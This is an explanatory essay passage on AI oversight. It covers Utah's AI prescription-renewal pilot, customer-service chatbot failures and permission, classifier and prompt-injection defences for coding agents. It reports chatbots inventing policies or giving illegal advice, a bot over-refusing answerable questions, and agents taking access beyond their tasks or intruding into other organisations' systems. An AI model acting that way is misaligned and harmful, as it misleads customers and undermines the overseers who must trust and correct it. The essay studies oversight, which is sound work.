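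Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily suspend state rules so that a company can test a product. It signed the contract with Doctronic and the state's licensing division in October 2025, although the published copy is still headed *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The FDA, which cleared the retinal test in the previous section, has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

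### Who can use it and what it asks

Utah residents can use the system if they open a free account, prove their identity and photograph their pill bottle or an old label. The software matches the name and looks up the prescription in Surescripts, a network with records of the medicines pharmacies have dispensed. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it must send the case to a doctor.

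It then asks what the medicine is for, whether it works, and whether the patient has side effects, allergies or new symptoms. It also asks about other medicines, recent changes in health and any laboratory tests that were due. It can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a new medicine or change a dose. After a limited number of renewals, the patient has to see a clinician in person or by video.

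The agreement lists 192 medicines, including blood pressure tablets, antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners. It excludes controlled substances and lists no injections. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) says the list also leaves out drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. That is hard to reconcile with the list, which includes metformin, a diabetes drug for which the memo names kidney tests as relevant.

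The memo also proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, and requiring recent laboratory results for some blood thinners. The state has since dropped two drugs, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026).

The system must escalate a case that falls outside clinical guidelines, is medically complex, contains conflicting information or suggests a complication from the medicine. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and refer it to a Doctronic doctor.

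### Who is liable

If Doctronic keeps to the agreement, the state will not take action against it for unlicensed practice. The clinician whose name appears on an AI-issued renewal gets similar protection from professional discipline. Patients can still sue the company.

Doctronic's terms of service contradicted this, stating that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". They also capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In the May memo, the office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. Slides from the State of Utah list updated liability terms among the changes to the pilot. Fortune (2026) reported that Doctronic also has malpractice insurance that covers the AI. But according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford,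 found the contract unclear about the company's accountability for injuries.

### Three stages of review

The agreement reduces the doctors' role as the number of patients grows:

| Stage | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, after it has gone out |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

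Stage 1 is the only stage in which a doctor reviews renewals before they are issued. From stage 2, a doctor who finds a mistake may have to contact a patient who is already taking the tablets.

The company has described a stricter first stage than the one in the agreement. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reported that doctors would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine, or 2,250 across the nine classes on the list. Under the agreement, the first stage covers 250 patients in total. If those patients were spread evenly over the 192 drugs, only six or seven would be taking one of the five drugs that prevent blood clots.

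The system must demonstrate "consistent safety" to leave stage 1, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). The agreement lists three measures for stage 1: how many requests the AI approves, how often doctors agree with it and whether prescriptions reach the pharmacy. Stage 2 adds how often patients and pharmacists ask for a doctor, and stage 3 adds patient satisfaction and speed. None of the measures has a pass mark, so the office must decide what counts as consistent.

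The office can change or cancel the pilot at any time. Doctronic must send the office monthly reports and pass on complaints and any harm it learns of. But no error rate would automatically bring back doctors' review before release. It would be better to set one in advance, because once thousands of patients depend on quick renewals, the office will be under pressure to explain away a high error rate.

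Utah has tightened some of these terms in newer pilots. August AI, another company that will renew prescriptions, needs written approval from regulators before it reduces human oversight, HealthDay reported. A physician chosen by the state's medical licensing board oversees the reviews at Nolla Health, whose app prescribes acne creams.

Doctronic's pilot was still in stage 1 seven months after it began, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news report from October, also describes doctors approving every renewal, though it may rely on older information. The agreement's first 12 months ended around 24 October 2026, and Doctronic could ask for one extension of up to 12 more months. HealthDay wrote in November that the state had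 kept the programme but did not mention an extension.

### What 250 reviews without an error would prove

Suppose doctors review 250 renewals and find nothing wrong. The system could still make mistakes, because a rare error may not turn up in so few cases. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of 250 correct renewals in a row is (1 − p)²⁵⁰. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which such a run would have only a 5% chance:

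(1 − p)²⁵⁰ = 0.05

p ≈ 3 ÷ 250 = 1.2%

An error rate of 1.2% would mean about 1,200 errors in 100,000 renewals. If the next 1,000 reviews were also free of errors, the bound would fall to 3 ÷ 1,250, or 0.24%, about 240 errors in 100,000.

The bound is much weaker for any one group of drugs. With six error-free reviews of drugs that prevent clots, the same calculation gives an upper bound of about 39%, so the 250 reviews would provide very little evidence about some of the riskiest medicines on the list.

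Even the 1.2% bound holds only if the reviewers catch every error, and they would probably miss some because of automation bias. If they catch only half, the bound doubles to 2.4%.

The calculation also assumes that later patients resemble the first 250. Early users may be healthier or more comfortable with technology than later ones, and the office's memo says this selection effect is unknown. The software may also change. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, and it hopes to add more medicines. The count should start again after a major change, because reviews of the old version would be weak evidence about a more permissive one.

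Sampling in stage 3 would be slow to find rare errors. Suppose the system issues 1,000 renewals a month, one of which contains a serious mistake. A 10% sample would take ten months on average to include such a case, and a 5% sample would take 20.

### The first five months

In the published results, the AI recommended renewal for 72 of every 100 requests and sent the other 28 to a doctor. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 9%.

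A second doctor then reviewed those cases and usually thought the extra information was unnecessary. Counting a renewal as appropriate if either doctor accepted it raises the figure to 97%. This count is generous because the second doctor saw only the renewals that the first had questioned, and might have questioned some that the first approved.

In the remaining 3% of recommended renewals, both doctors wanted more information, which doesn't mean the renewal was wrong. About three months into the pilot, the office's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, listed the disagreements reported so far as ranging from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". Nobody had reported a serious safety incident. But the ratings came from Doctronic, its own doctors did the reviews, and the sample was small. The state has since started an independent evaluation.

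The doctors considered 31% of the escalations overly cautious, or about nine of every 100 requests. The office welcomed this caution in a new system, but it means those patients wait for a doctor they may not need.

The 91% figure is more relevant to renewals than Doctronic's better-known claim that its AI matched doctors' treatment plans in 99.2% of cases. The 99.2% comes from 500 urgent care consultations, in a study the company's founders co-wrote.

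### A patient who does not mention a change

A hypothetical patient has taken metformin for years. Since his last prescription, a hospital has found that his kidneys are working poorly. Metformin leaves the body through the kidneys, so a doctor might lower the dose or stop the drug. The patient doesn't connect his kidneys with his diabetes tablets.

He passes the identity check, and his pill bottle matches the pharmacy record. Surescripts lists the medication he collected but not the hospital's findings. When the AI asks about new medical events and laboratory tests, he says that nothing important has changed and that he had a blood test recently. Nothing in his answers conflicts, so nothing prompts the system to escalate.

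In stage 1, a doctor reads the same answers. She may ask for the kidney result, as some reviewers did in other cases, and that would probably stop the renewal. If she doesn't ask, she approves it, and the case counts as agreement between doctor and AI. In stage 2, she might ask only after the patient has collected 90 days of tablets. In stage 3, there is at least a 90% chance that no doctor looks at the case.

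On paper, every detail matches the documented scenario, so more reviews of the same kind would not reveal the problem. Reviewers would have to compare a sample of renewals with the patients' full medical records, or call some patients a few weeks later.

A busy doctor could make the same mistake. The office argues in its memo that doctors who cover for a colleague often approve renewals with little individual review, and that Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill from their own records. But it concedes that a full record matters most in long-term illness, and that a pharmacist may know the patient in a way the AI does not.

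The office considered requiring access to the patient's medical record or a free video appointment, but instead recommended that Doctronic only have to suggest both. Patients could decline if the company recorded why. This rule would make the patient with kidney disease safer only if he accepted.

Requiring a medical record for every renewal would exclude many people the pilot is meant to help, since about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. Requiring records only for certain drugs would exclude fewer of them. For example, the system could require a recent kidney result before renewing metformin, much as the office proposed for some blood thinners. The decision would then depend on a test result instead of on what the patient thinks is worth mentioning.

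### Deliberate misuse

Other users may mislead the system on purpose. An outside security team found potential vulnerabilities to this in tests, according to the office's status page. The office concluded that the safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely and that hard limits prevent the system from dispensing controlled substances. These conclusions are more reassuring about honest patients than about people who set out to deceive the system. In stage 1, a doctor may also catch a suspicious request before it reaches the pharmacy. A new security test before stage 2 would show how well the system resists deception without that review.

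### Missed doses and the doctors' objections

The state justifies the pilot by arguing that people are harmed when they run out of medicine. The office's memo cites estimates that link missed medication to about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States and $100–300 billion in avoidable costs. New patients in Utah may wait weeks or months for an appointment, whereas an AI renewal could take minutes. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that about 30% of the problem comes from difficulty getting a prescription, and he includes patients who can't afford the medicine in that figure.

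Faster renewals would address only part of that. The pilot helps most when a patient would otherwise have gone without tablets. Someone whose doctor would have renewed the prescription gains convenience but may lose a check against their medical record. Asking users what they would have done without the service would help tell the two groups apart. After three months, the office had only anecdotal evidence of benefits, such as service in several languages and at any hour.

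In an April letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It argued that each renewal requires a clinician to reassess the patient, and that people who refill without assessment may stay on unsuitable treatment for years. The American College of Physicians also opposes letting an AI approve renewals without a doctor's review at the time, because a refill request can be a chance to notice that a condition is getting worse.

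The state refused to suspend the pilot, arguing that a doctor was reviewing every renewal. That was a good answer for stage 1, but much of the doctors' concern is about what happens when this review ends. The office has since formed a working group with the board and invited it to examine how often the AI escalates cases and how often doctors agree with it. To judge whether stage 2 is safe, the board would also need to know what happened to patients after their renewals.

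## Customer service chatbots: questions nobody planned for

In Utah's pilot, a doctor still approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. Companies that use customer service chatbots rarely have anyone check an answer before the customer reads it. Instead, they limit what the bot may answer and let it transfer customers to staff. In three well-known failures, people asked ordinary questions on supported topics, and the organisations are not known to have noticed the wrong answers until a customer or a reporter pointed them out.

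### Confining a general model to one job

Many service bots run on a large language model, which can write about almost anything. Suppose a bicycle shop wants its bot to deal only with orders, repairs and returns. It can restrict the model in several ways:

| Restriction | What it does | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Describe the bot's job and what it should refuse | The model's compliance |
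| Approved documents | Give the model passages from the shop's policies that match the question | Software selects the passages, but the model may depart from them |
| Topic filter | Blocks questions on other subjects before the model answers | Software |
| Permitted actions | Let the bot look up an order but not issue a refund | Software |
| Handover | Passes the customer to staff | Software if a fixed rule triggers it, otherwise the model's compliance |

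Limits enforced by software outside the model still apply when the model doesn't follow its instructions, but they cover only what the software was built to control. For example, a bot with no refund function can't pay out money, but it can still promise a customer a refund.

How well instructions keep a chatbot on topic depends heavily on the model. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) tested models with instructions for 21 roles, such as a bank helper and a medical scheduler, by asking general knowledge questions that the bots should have refused. GPT-5 refused 98% of the plain questions but only 63% of those reworded to look like part of the job. Claude Opus 4.1 refused about 95% of each kind. Llama-3.3 (70B), an open model, refused 70% of the plain questions and 4% of the disguised ones. Newer models may do better.

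A reminder after each question to follow the original instructions raised Llama's refusals of disguised questions from 4% to 85%, and Llama still accepted 98% of legitimate questions. The same reminder reduced the share of legitimate questions accepted by another open model, Gemma-3 (27B), from 74% to 37%. A company therefore has to test such a fix on the model it uses, with both questions the bot should answer and questions it should refuse.

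### Air Canada's bereavement fares

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot answered that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in that answer linked to another page of the website that ruled out applications after travel. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) records both texts.

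Moffatt booked flights there and back at the normal price and applied for a partial refund on 17 November. Someone at the airline could have prevented the misunderstanding on the first day, when Moffatt also phoned to ask how large the discount was. The representative said each flight would cost about $380, but there is no evidence that the two discussed applying afterwards. Moffatt emailed a screenshot on 5 February 2023, and the first employee known to have seen the error replied on 8 February, 89 days after the bot's answer. The employee admitted that the bot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the bot.

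Air Canada still refused to pay. It argued before the tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" because it treated the bot as a separate legal entity. He held that the bot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

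The airline also pointed out that the correct rule was on the linked page. Rivers replied that Air Canada had not explained why that page was more trustworthy than the bot, or why customers should check one part of its website against another. The airline relied on its contract terms but never submitted them. Rivers found that it had not taken reasonable care to make the bot accurate, and ordered it to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

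Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the bot worked, so the case isn't good evidence that a language model invented the rule. An employee may have typed a wrong answer into a script. Lei and colleagues mention the case as a warning about models that act outside their role, but Moffatt's question was the kind the bot was meant to answer, so a topic filter would have let it through.

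### The policy that Cursor's bot made up

In April 2025, users of Cursor, an AI programming tool, found that the software logged them out when they switched devices. One of them asked customer support about it and got an email signed "Sam". *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) reports that the email described the logouts as expected behaviour under a new login policy. According to the technology site eWeek, the email called one device per subscription "a core security feature".

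Cursor had no such policy, and Sam was a bot. The user posted the answer on Reddit, where others took it as official and some said they were cancelling their subscriptions. A Cursor representative corrected it there three hours later, according to the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua. The company found out quickly because its customers are programmers who complain in public. If the user had just cancelled, the bot might have sent the same answer to many more people.

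The logouts came from a bug that Cursor was still investigating. The question was on a supported topic, but no approved document could have contained the answer, because nobody at the company knew it yet. The bot should have replied that it didn't know and passed the email to a person.

### New York City's business chatbot

In October 2023, *Mayor Adams Releases First-of-Its-Kind Plan For Responsible Artificial Intelligence Use* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2023) announced a chatbot to help business owners with New York City's rules. Reporters were the first to document its errors publicly, about five months later. *NYC's AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law* (The Markup, 2024) found that the chatbot said employers could take a share of their workers' tips and landlords could discriminate by source of income, both of which are illegal. Quartz reported that the answer about tips even cited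 the city's own payroll information.

Kevin Kim, the city's commissioner for small businesses, told a panel that an error like Air Canada's "can't happen to government" (The Markup, 2024). The city left the bot online and put a more prominent warning on its page. The new text told users to double-check answers and not to treat them as legal advice (THE CITY, 2024). This left the checking to business owners, who were using the bot because they didn't know the rules.

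The city later improved some answers and appeared to limit which questions the bot would take. By the summer of 2025, the bot was refusing questions it should have answered. According to the NYC Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025), the city's technology office reviewed 48 questions that the bot should have been able to answer. The bot had not answered 23 of them. When auditors asked about business trash disposal, it replied that its knowledge was limited to city government topics, but it gave a detailed answer when they asked again. It gave no useful answer about a summer camp for a "kid 5 year old" but did for a "5 year old kid", so people who write imperfect English may have got less help.

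The technology office and the comptroller disagreed about how often the bot failed. Users asked more than 2,200 questions in July and August 2025 but rated only 70 of the answers, 50 of them negatively. The office counted those 50 as about 2% of all answers, while the comptroller counted them as 71% of rated answers. Neither figure shows how often the bot was wrong, because most answers went unrated and a business owner who gets a confident wrong answer about tips may well give it a thumbs up. A random sample of answers graded by staff who know the rules would have been much more informative.

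In January 2026, the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the bot "functionally unusable" and said he would end it to save money. The city had taken it down by 4 February (The Markup, *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot*, 2026), almost two years after the first report of its errors.

### Measuring whether a question fits

A topic filter needs a way to recognise questions outside the supported topics, which researchers call *out-of-scope detection*. The usual method is to score how well a question fits those topics and hand over anything on the wrong side of a threshold. Xu, Kang and Lü (2026), in *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection via MiniLM Embedding*, do this with a small program that runs before the model that answers. It turns each question into 384 numbers, so that questions with similar meanings are close together. Example questions on each topic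 form clusters, and each cluster gets a radius:

radius = average distance from the centre + λ × standard deviation

score = distance of the new question from the centre ÷ radius

The program calculates the score for every cluster. If the lowest score is above 1, the question is outside all the clusters and the program rejects it. Suppose the bicycle shop's example questions about returns are 0.8 from their centre on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the shop sets λ to 1. The radius is then 1.0. A question about sending back a helmet, at a distance of 0.7, gets through. A question about a tax return, at 1.4 from this centre and further from the others, goes to staff. Raising λ widens every cluster, so fewer legitimate questions go to staff but more unsuitable ones get through.

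Researchers have long compared such detectors on CLINC150, a dataset that Stefan Larson and colleagues published in 2019. It has 150 supported types of request in ten domains, plus questions that fit none of those types. Many earlier classifiers had to assign every question to a type they knew, even when none fit, and the dataset let researchers measure this weakness.

*When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (Rodrigues and Vas, August 2026) tested several systems on 5,500 of the dataset's questions, 1,000 of them out of scope. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model given only the list of question types, detected 85.6% of the out-of-scope questions. RoBERTa, an older kind of model trained on the dataset, detected 58.1%. But RoBERTa sorted 96.0% of the supported questions correctly, compared with 89.2% for Claude. It also answered in about 2 milliseconds, while Claude took about a second,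 a delay that hardly matters in a text chat.

Out-of-scope questions can be harder to detect when a chatbot covers many topics. *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (2025) reports that, on one of its two datasets, all the language models it tested detected out-of-scope remarks better when they had fewer types to choose from. New York expanded its bot from business questions to general city services in March 2025, which would have made detection harder if the bot's filter worked in a similar way.

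### What the threshold costs

Suppose a company gets 10,000 questions, of which 200 are out of scope. Its detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest:

200 × 0.90 = 180 out-of-scope questions go to staff

9,800 × 0.05 = 490 supported questions also go to staff

180 + 490 = 670 handovers, and 20 out-of-scope questions get through

Almost three quarters of the handovers are unnecessary because, as with guns in schools, the cases the detector is looking for are rare. The published results of Rodrigues and Vas imply that Claude wrongly flagged about 3.5% of the supported questions and RoBERTa about 0.2%. With the same 10,000 questions, those rates would give:

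| Detector | Out-of-scope questions caught | Let through | Needless handovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 180 | 20 | 490 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 171 | 29 | about 340 |
| RoBERTa | 116 | 84 | about 25 |

Claude catches 55 more out-of-scope questions than RoBERTa but causes about 315 more needless handovers, or roughly six for each extra catch. This is a good trade if a wrong answer is worse for the company than six short conversations with staff, but a bad one if the extra handovers create a long queue or if, as in New York, the bot refuses the question without offering a person.

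### A supported topic with no answer

None of these detectors would have stopped the answers from Air Canada, Cursor or New York. They check whether a question resembles the supported topics, and a question about logouts looks the same whether or not the company's documents explain them. In the example, 9,310 supported questions get past the detector. If the documents contain no answer to 3% of them, that's about 280 questions, compared with the 20 out-of-scope ones that get through. The model may answer these with full confidence, but its confidence is as poor a guide to accuracy here as it is on unfamiliar medical scans.

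A second check should therefore look at the answer. Software can compare each claim in the answer with the approved passages and hand the question to a person if any claim is unsupported. Requiring a link isn't enough. Air Canada's bot linked to a page that contradicted its answer, and New York's cited official information to support illegal advice. Comparing the answer with the linked page could have caught the Air Canada error. But the program that makes the comparison is often another language model, which also makes mistakes, and it can't detect an error in the approved document.

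Suppose this check catches 80% of the 280 unsupported answers and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,030:

280 × 0.80 = 224 wrong answers stopped

9,030 × 0.05 ≈ 452 correct answers held back

The check sends about 676 more questions to staff, roughly doubling their work. At $5 per question, that costs $3,380, or about $15 for each wrong answer it stops. That seems well worth paying for a bot that advises on refunds or employment law.

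### After the handover

Few companies publish how often their bots hand customers over to a person or what happens next, so the evidence is mostly anecdotal. The payment company Klarna is the best-known firm to have gone back to human staff. Amiram Shachar, who runs the security company Upwind, told Goldman that Klarna reversed its plan to replace all its human agents after complaints about invented answers. His account is second-hand and has no figures, so it doesn't establish how many errors Klarna's bot made or whether the staff made fewer.

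A bot can also fail to hand a customer over to a person. Melanie Warrick, a Cursor customer, told Goldman that support sent her the same canned reply several times, probably from an AI, without fixing her problem. She stopped using the product. A fixed rule could prevent this by sending customers to a person when they write a second time about the same problem, so the model wouldn't have to detect that its first answer had failed.

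Staff also need to see what the bot has already said. If the representative Moffatt phoned had been able to see the chat, the airline might have corrected the mistake before the first flight.

A new bug or policy change can lead hundreds of customers to ask staff the same question at once, much as the blackout sent Waymo's agents a surge of requests. The customer service surge is easier to handle because one answer usually suits everyone. Software could group similar questions that have no supporting document and show them to an employee, who writes a single approved reply. This could have alerted Cursor to the logout bug before its bot made up a reason for it.

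The savings are large enough to explain why companies accept some errors. Having staff answer all 10,000 questions at $5 each would cost $50,000. With the bot and the first detector, the 670 handovers cost $3,350, so the company saves $46,650 before paying for the software. If about 300 customers get wrong answers, the bot still saves money unless the average error costs more than about $155. Air Canada paid several times that for one wrong answer, but most customers never make a claim.

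That calculation leaves out harm to other people. If a restaurant owner in New York had followed the bot's advice on tips, the waiters would have lost money, and the city would have had no reason to record an error.

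## Software agents: permission requests and open-ended tasks

The bicycle shop could limit its chatbot by giving it only a few functions, such as looking up an order. A *software agent* is a language model with tools that change things, for example by editing files, running programs or sending messages, and the model chooses which tool to use next. Companies often release agents for a purpose as broad as "software development", which covers both correcting a spelling mistake and deleting a customer database.

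### How one request becomes many actions

Suppose the shop's developer asks an agent to stop the website from creating duplicate customer accounts. The software around the model sends it the request and a description of the tools it can use. The model replies with a command, such as a search for the code that creates accounts. The software runs the command and returns the result, and the model picks the next command. The model might find that the code treats "Ana@" and "ana@" as different addresses, correct one line and run the tests.

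The developer asked only about new duplicates, but the agent may find 400 existing ones in the database and start deleting them too. Some of those accounts could belong to couples who share an email address.

A list of permitted tools isn't enough to determine whether an agent may take a particular action. Many agents have a *shell*, a tool that runs any command a programmer could type, so permission to use it includes permission to delete files. The order of commands matters too. With ten possible commands at each step, a task of 20 steps has 10²⁰ possible sequences.

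Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that developers can't list every sequence of actions and every failure, because agents are meant to work without step-by-step instructions. They add that most companies using agents can't afford to test long tasks thoroughly, and conclude that people have to judge an agent's actions while it runs. Software can also limit what an agent is able to do, so human judgment is only part of the solution.

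### Asking before every action

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, originally asked by default for approval of every file change and every shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). The shop's developer would have to approve the correction, the tests and the deletion separately, and the last request would give her a chance to remember the couples.

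By then she may have approved dozens of harmless requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* gives an earlier figure of 93%. If the rise is real, the agent may be proposing fewer bad commands, or users may be checking less.

The approval rate can't tell these explanations apart. Take 1,000 requests, of which 30 are harmful, and two invented reviewers:

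| Reviewer | Requests approved | Harmful requests stopped | Harmless requests rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads every request and judges it correctly | 97% | 30 | 0 |
| Rejects 3% at random without reading | 97% | about 1 | about 29 |

Measuring whether people catch harmful permission requests requires knowing which requests are harmful. For a coding study, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, although approving it ran nothing dangerous. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more other requests.

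This is strong evidence that people approve dangerous commands, and the decline over a session suggests fatigue is one reason. But it doesn't show that working developers miss 86% of such commands. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but they weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose. Some may have read the command without recognising the danger, or assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. Anthropic also used the result to justify a product change it wanted to make.

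A company could run the same test on its own developers. Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting known errors in an agent's output and giving reviewers who miss them a break or retraining. They also recommend measuring whether reviewers spend less time on each review while approving just as often. They warn that this is workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the data to judge employees' performance.

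Many users avoid permission requests. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that automatically approves certain shell commands, and 62% of users had either turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Requesting permission for every action may therefore lead to less oversight than requesting it rarely.

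### Approving a plan or a type of action

A developer can approve a plan before the agent starts instead of approving each command. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of permission requests. People evidently read plans more closely. But a developer may also reject a plan because she prefers another solution, so the 39% doesn't measure how often users catch something dangerous.

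A plan to "fix account creation and remove existing duplicates" would let her object before any work begins. But the agent may find the 400 duplicates only after she has approved a plan that doesn't mention them. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated a plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent would do. A plan limits the agent only if software checks each action against the plan and asks for approval again when the agent goes beyond it.

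Rules by type of action need fewer decisions. The shop could let the agent read files and run tests freely, require approval for changes to the live database, and block it from sending customer data anywhere. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 actions by customers' agents and classified only 0.8% as irreversible. If the same share applied to a task with 200 actions, requests about irreversible actions alone would be rare:

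200 × 0.008 = 1.6 requests instead of 200

A developer can read one or two requests properly. The 0.8% figure is uncertain because a Claude model classified each action without seeing the rest of the session. Many of the actions also came from long coding tasks with repeated file edits, so the share could be much higher for an agent that writes to customers.

Rules also fail when they're too broad. About 43% of the command-line users had approved programs such as Python, and another 5% had approved every shell command. A rule that permits Python permits any program written in Python, including one that deletes the customer database. The shop therefore needs to limit which files and databases the agent can reach, whatever program it runs. It can do this with a *sandbox*, an isolated environment for the agent's tools. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes as safe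 but laborious, because someone has to configure each new capability.

### A second program as the reviewer

Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans have started in "auto mode" unless the user or an administrator has chosen otherwise. A separate classifier checks each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment, so the user is on the loop for most actions. After a block, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user goes back to approving actions by hand.

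Anthropic gave the classifier the same 1,053 dangerous commands, and it blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The published figures also allow a comparison of the overlap:

| Who blocked the command | Commands |
|---|---|
| Both the tester and the classifier | 137 |
| Only the classifier | 800 |
| Only the tester | 6 |
| Neither | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the classifier and a human reviewer would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier did alone, because reviewers approved nearly everything.

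Simon Willison, a developer who writes about AI tools, accepts that the classifier is better than constant requests but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still get through. The experiment also included no comparable test of how often the classifier blocks safe commands. At Gusto, one of the companies that use auto mode, about 10% of sessions include a block, but there is no count of how many were justified.

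Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and a model graded the harm.

Outside companies tested the classifier against deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. The 7% figure includes results from attacks Anthropic had never seen, so the improvement didn't come only from memorising known attacks.

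Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions for the agent in a web page or file that it reads. Willison worries about this more than about accidents. None of the 720 attempts against auto mode succeeded. But even with the permission checks off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, or less than once in 720 attempts. Since the models resisted almost every attack without the classifier, the test is weak evidence of how much protection it added.

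Anthropic also describes three cases from its own offices, all of which the classifier stopped. In one, an agent couldn't upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public website instead. In another, an agent asked to set up read-only access to billing chose a role with full administrative control. Both agents had legitimate tasks but far more freedom than those tasks required. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed more serious cases, in which agents they were testing exceeded their authorised scope and got into other organisations' systems.

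The classifier could probably stop the shop's agent from deleting 400 accounts, because it can detect a mass deletion without any information about the couples. But it then has to pass the decision to a person, so the design still depends on someone reading the request carefully, which is the weakness it was meant to avoid. A developer who gets one request in an hour may read it more carefully than one who gets fifty, but Anthropic hasn't published data on these requests. Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

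### Watching, interrupting and reviewing later

Before auto mode became the default, many experienced users had already stopped approving each action. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that the share rose to more than 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the work the agent does before it stops or someone stops it.

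Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving actions to monitoring them. That is plausible, but an agent that runs without approvals also gets further off course before anyone corrects it, so users would need to interrupt more even if they watched no more closely. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), and 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow or did too much. Preventing damage was not a common reason. The data can't show how many harmful actions went unnoticed.

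The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, which is short enough to watch. But by early January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes, while people in the experiments Bainbridge cited could keep watch for only about half an hour. Even an attentive developer can't interrupt a deletion that takes less than a second.

An agent can also stop on its own to ask the user a question. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Stopping to ask would help the shop most if the agent did so before removing the existing duplicates. But only 11% of Claude Code's stops were to get approval or confirmation for an action, while 35% were to offer a choice between approaches. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Code may ask unnecessary questions or fail to stop at the right moments.

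If nobody can watch an agent work, people can review its records afterwards. Faas and colleagues studied this kind of review with a learning assistant, not a software agent. Tutors reviewed the assistant's chats with students, who produced 2,493 interactions, far too many to supervise live. In the ninth week, the team added a filter for choosing which conversations to review and a page for sharing difficult ones with other tutors. The tutors valued both, and some found the work less monotonous with the filter.

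The new interface didn't resolve the tutors' disagreements. Because nobody had decided how the assistant should behave, they gave it contradictory feedback and noticed the contradictions. An interface can make such disagreements visible, but the people responsible for the product have to set the standard. The shop has the same problem if one developer praises an agent for cleaning up duplicates without being asked and another reports the cleanup as an error. The study measured the tutors' experience of the work, not how many errors they caught, so it can't show that the changes made oversight more effective.

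Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a possible feedback loop, which they have not measured, if developers use approvals to train later models. A tired reviewer would approve a confident summary that is easy to skim, and training would then reward more summaries like it.

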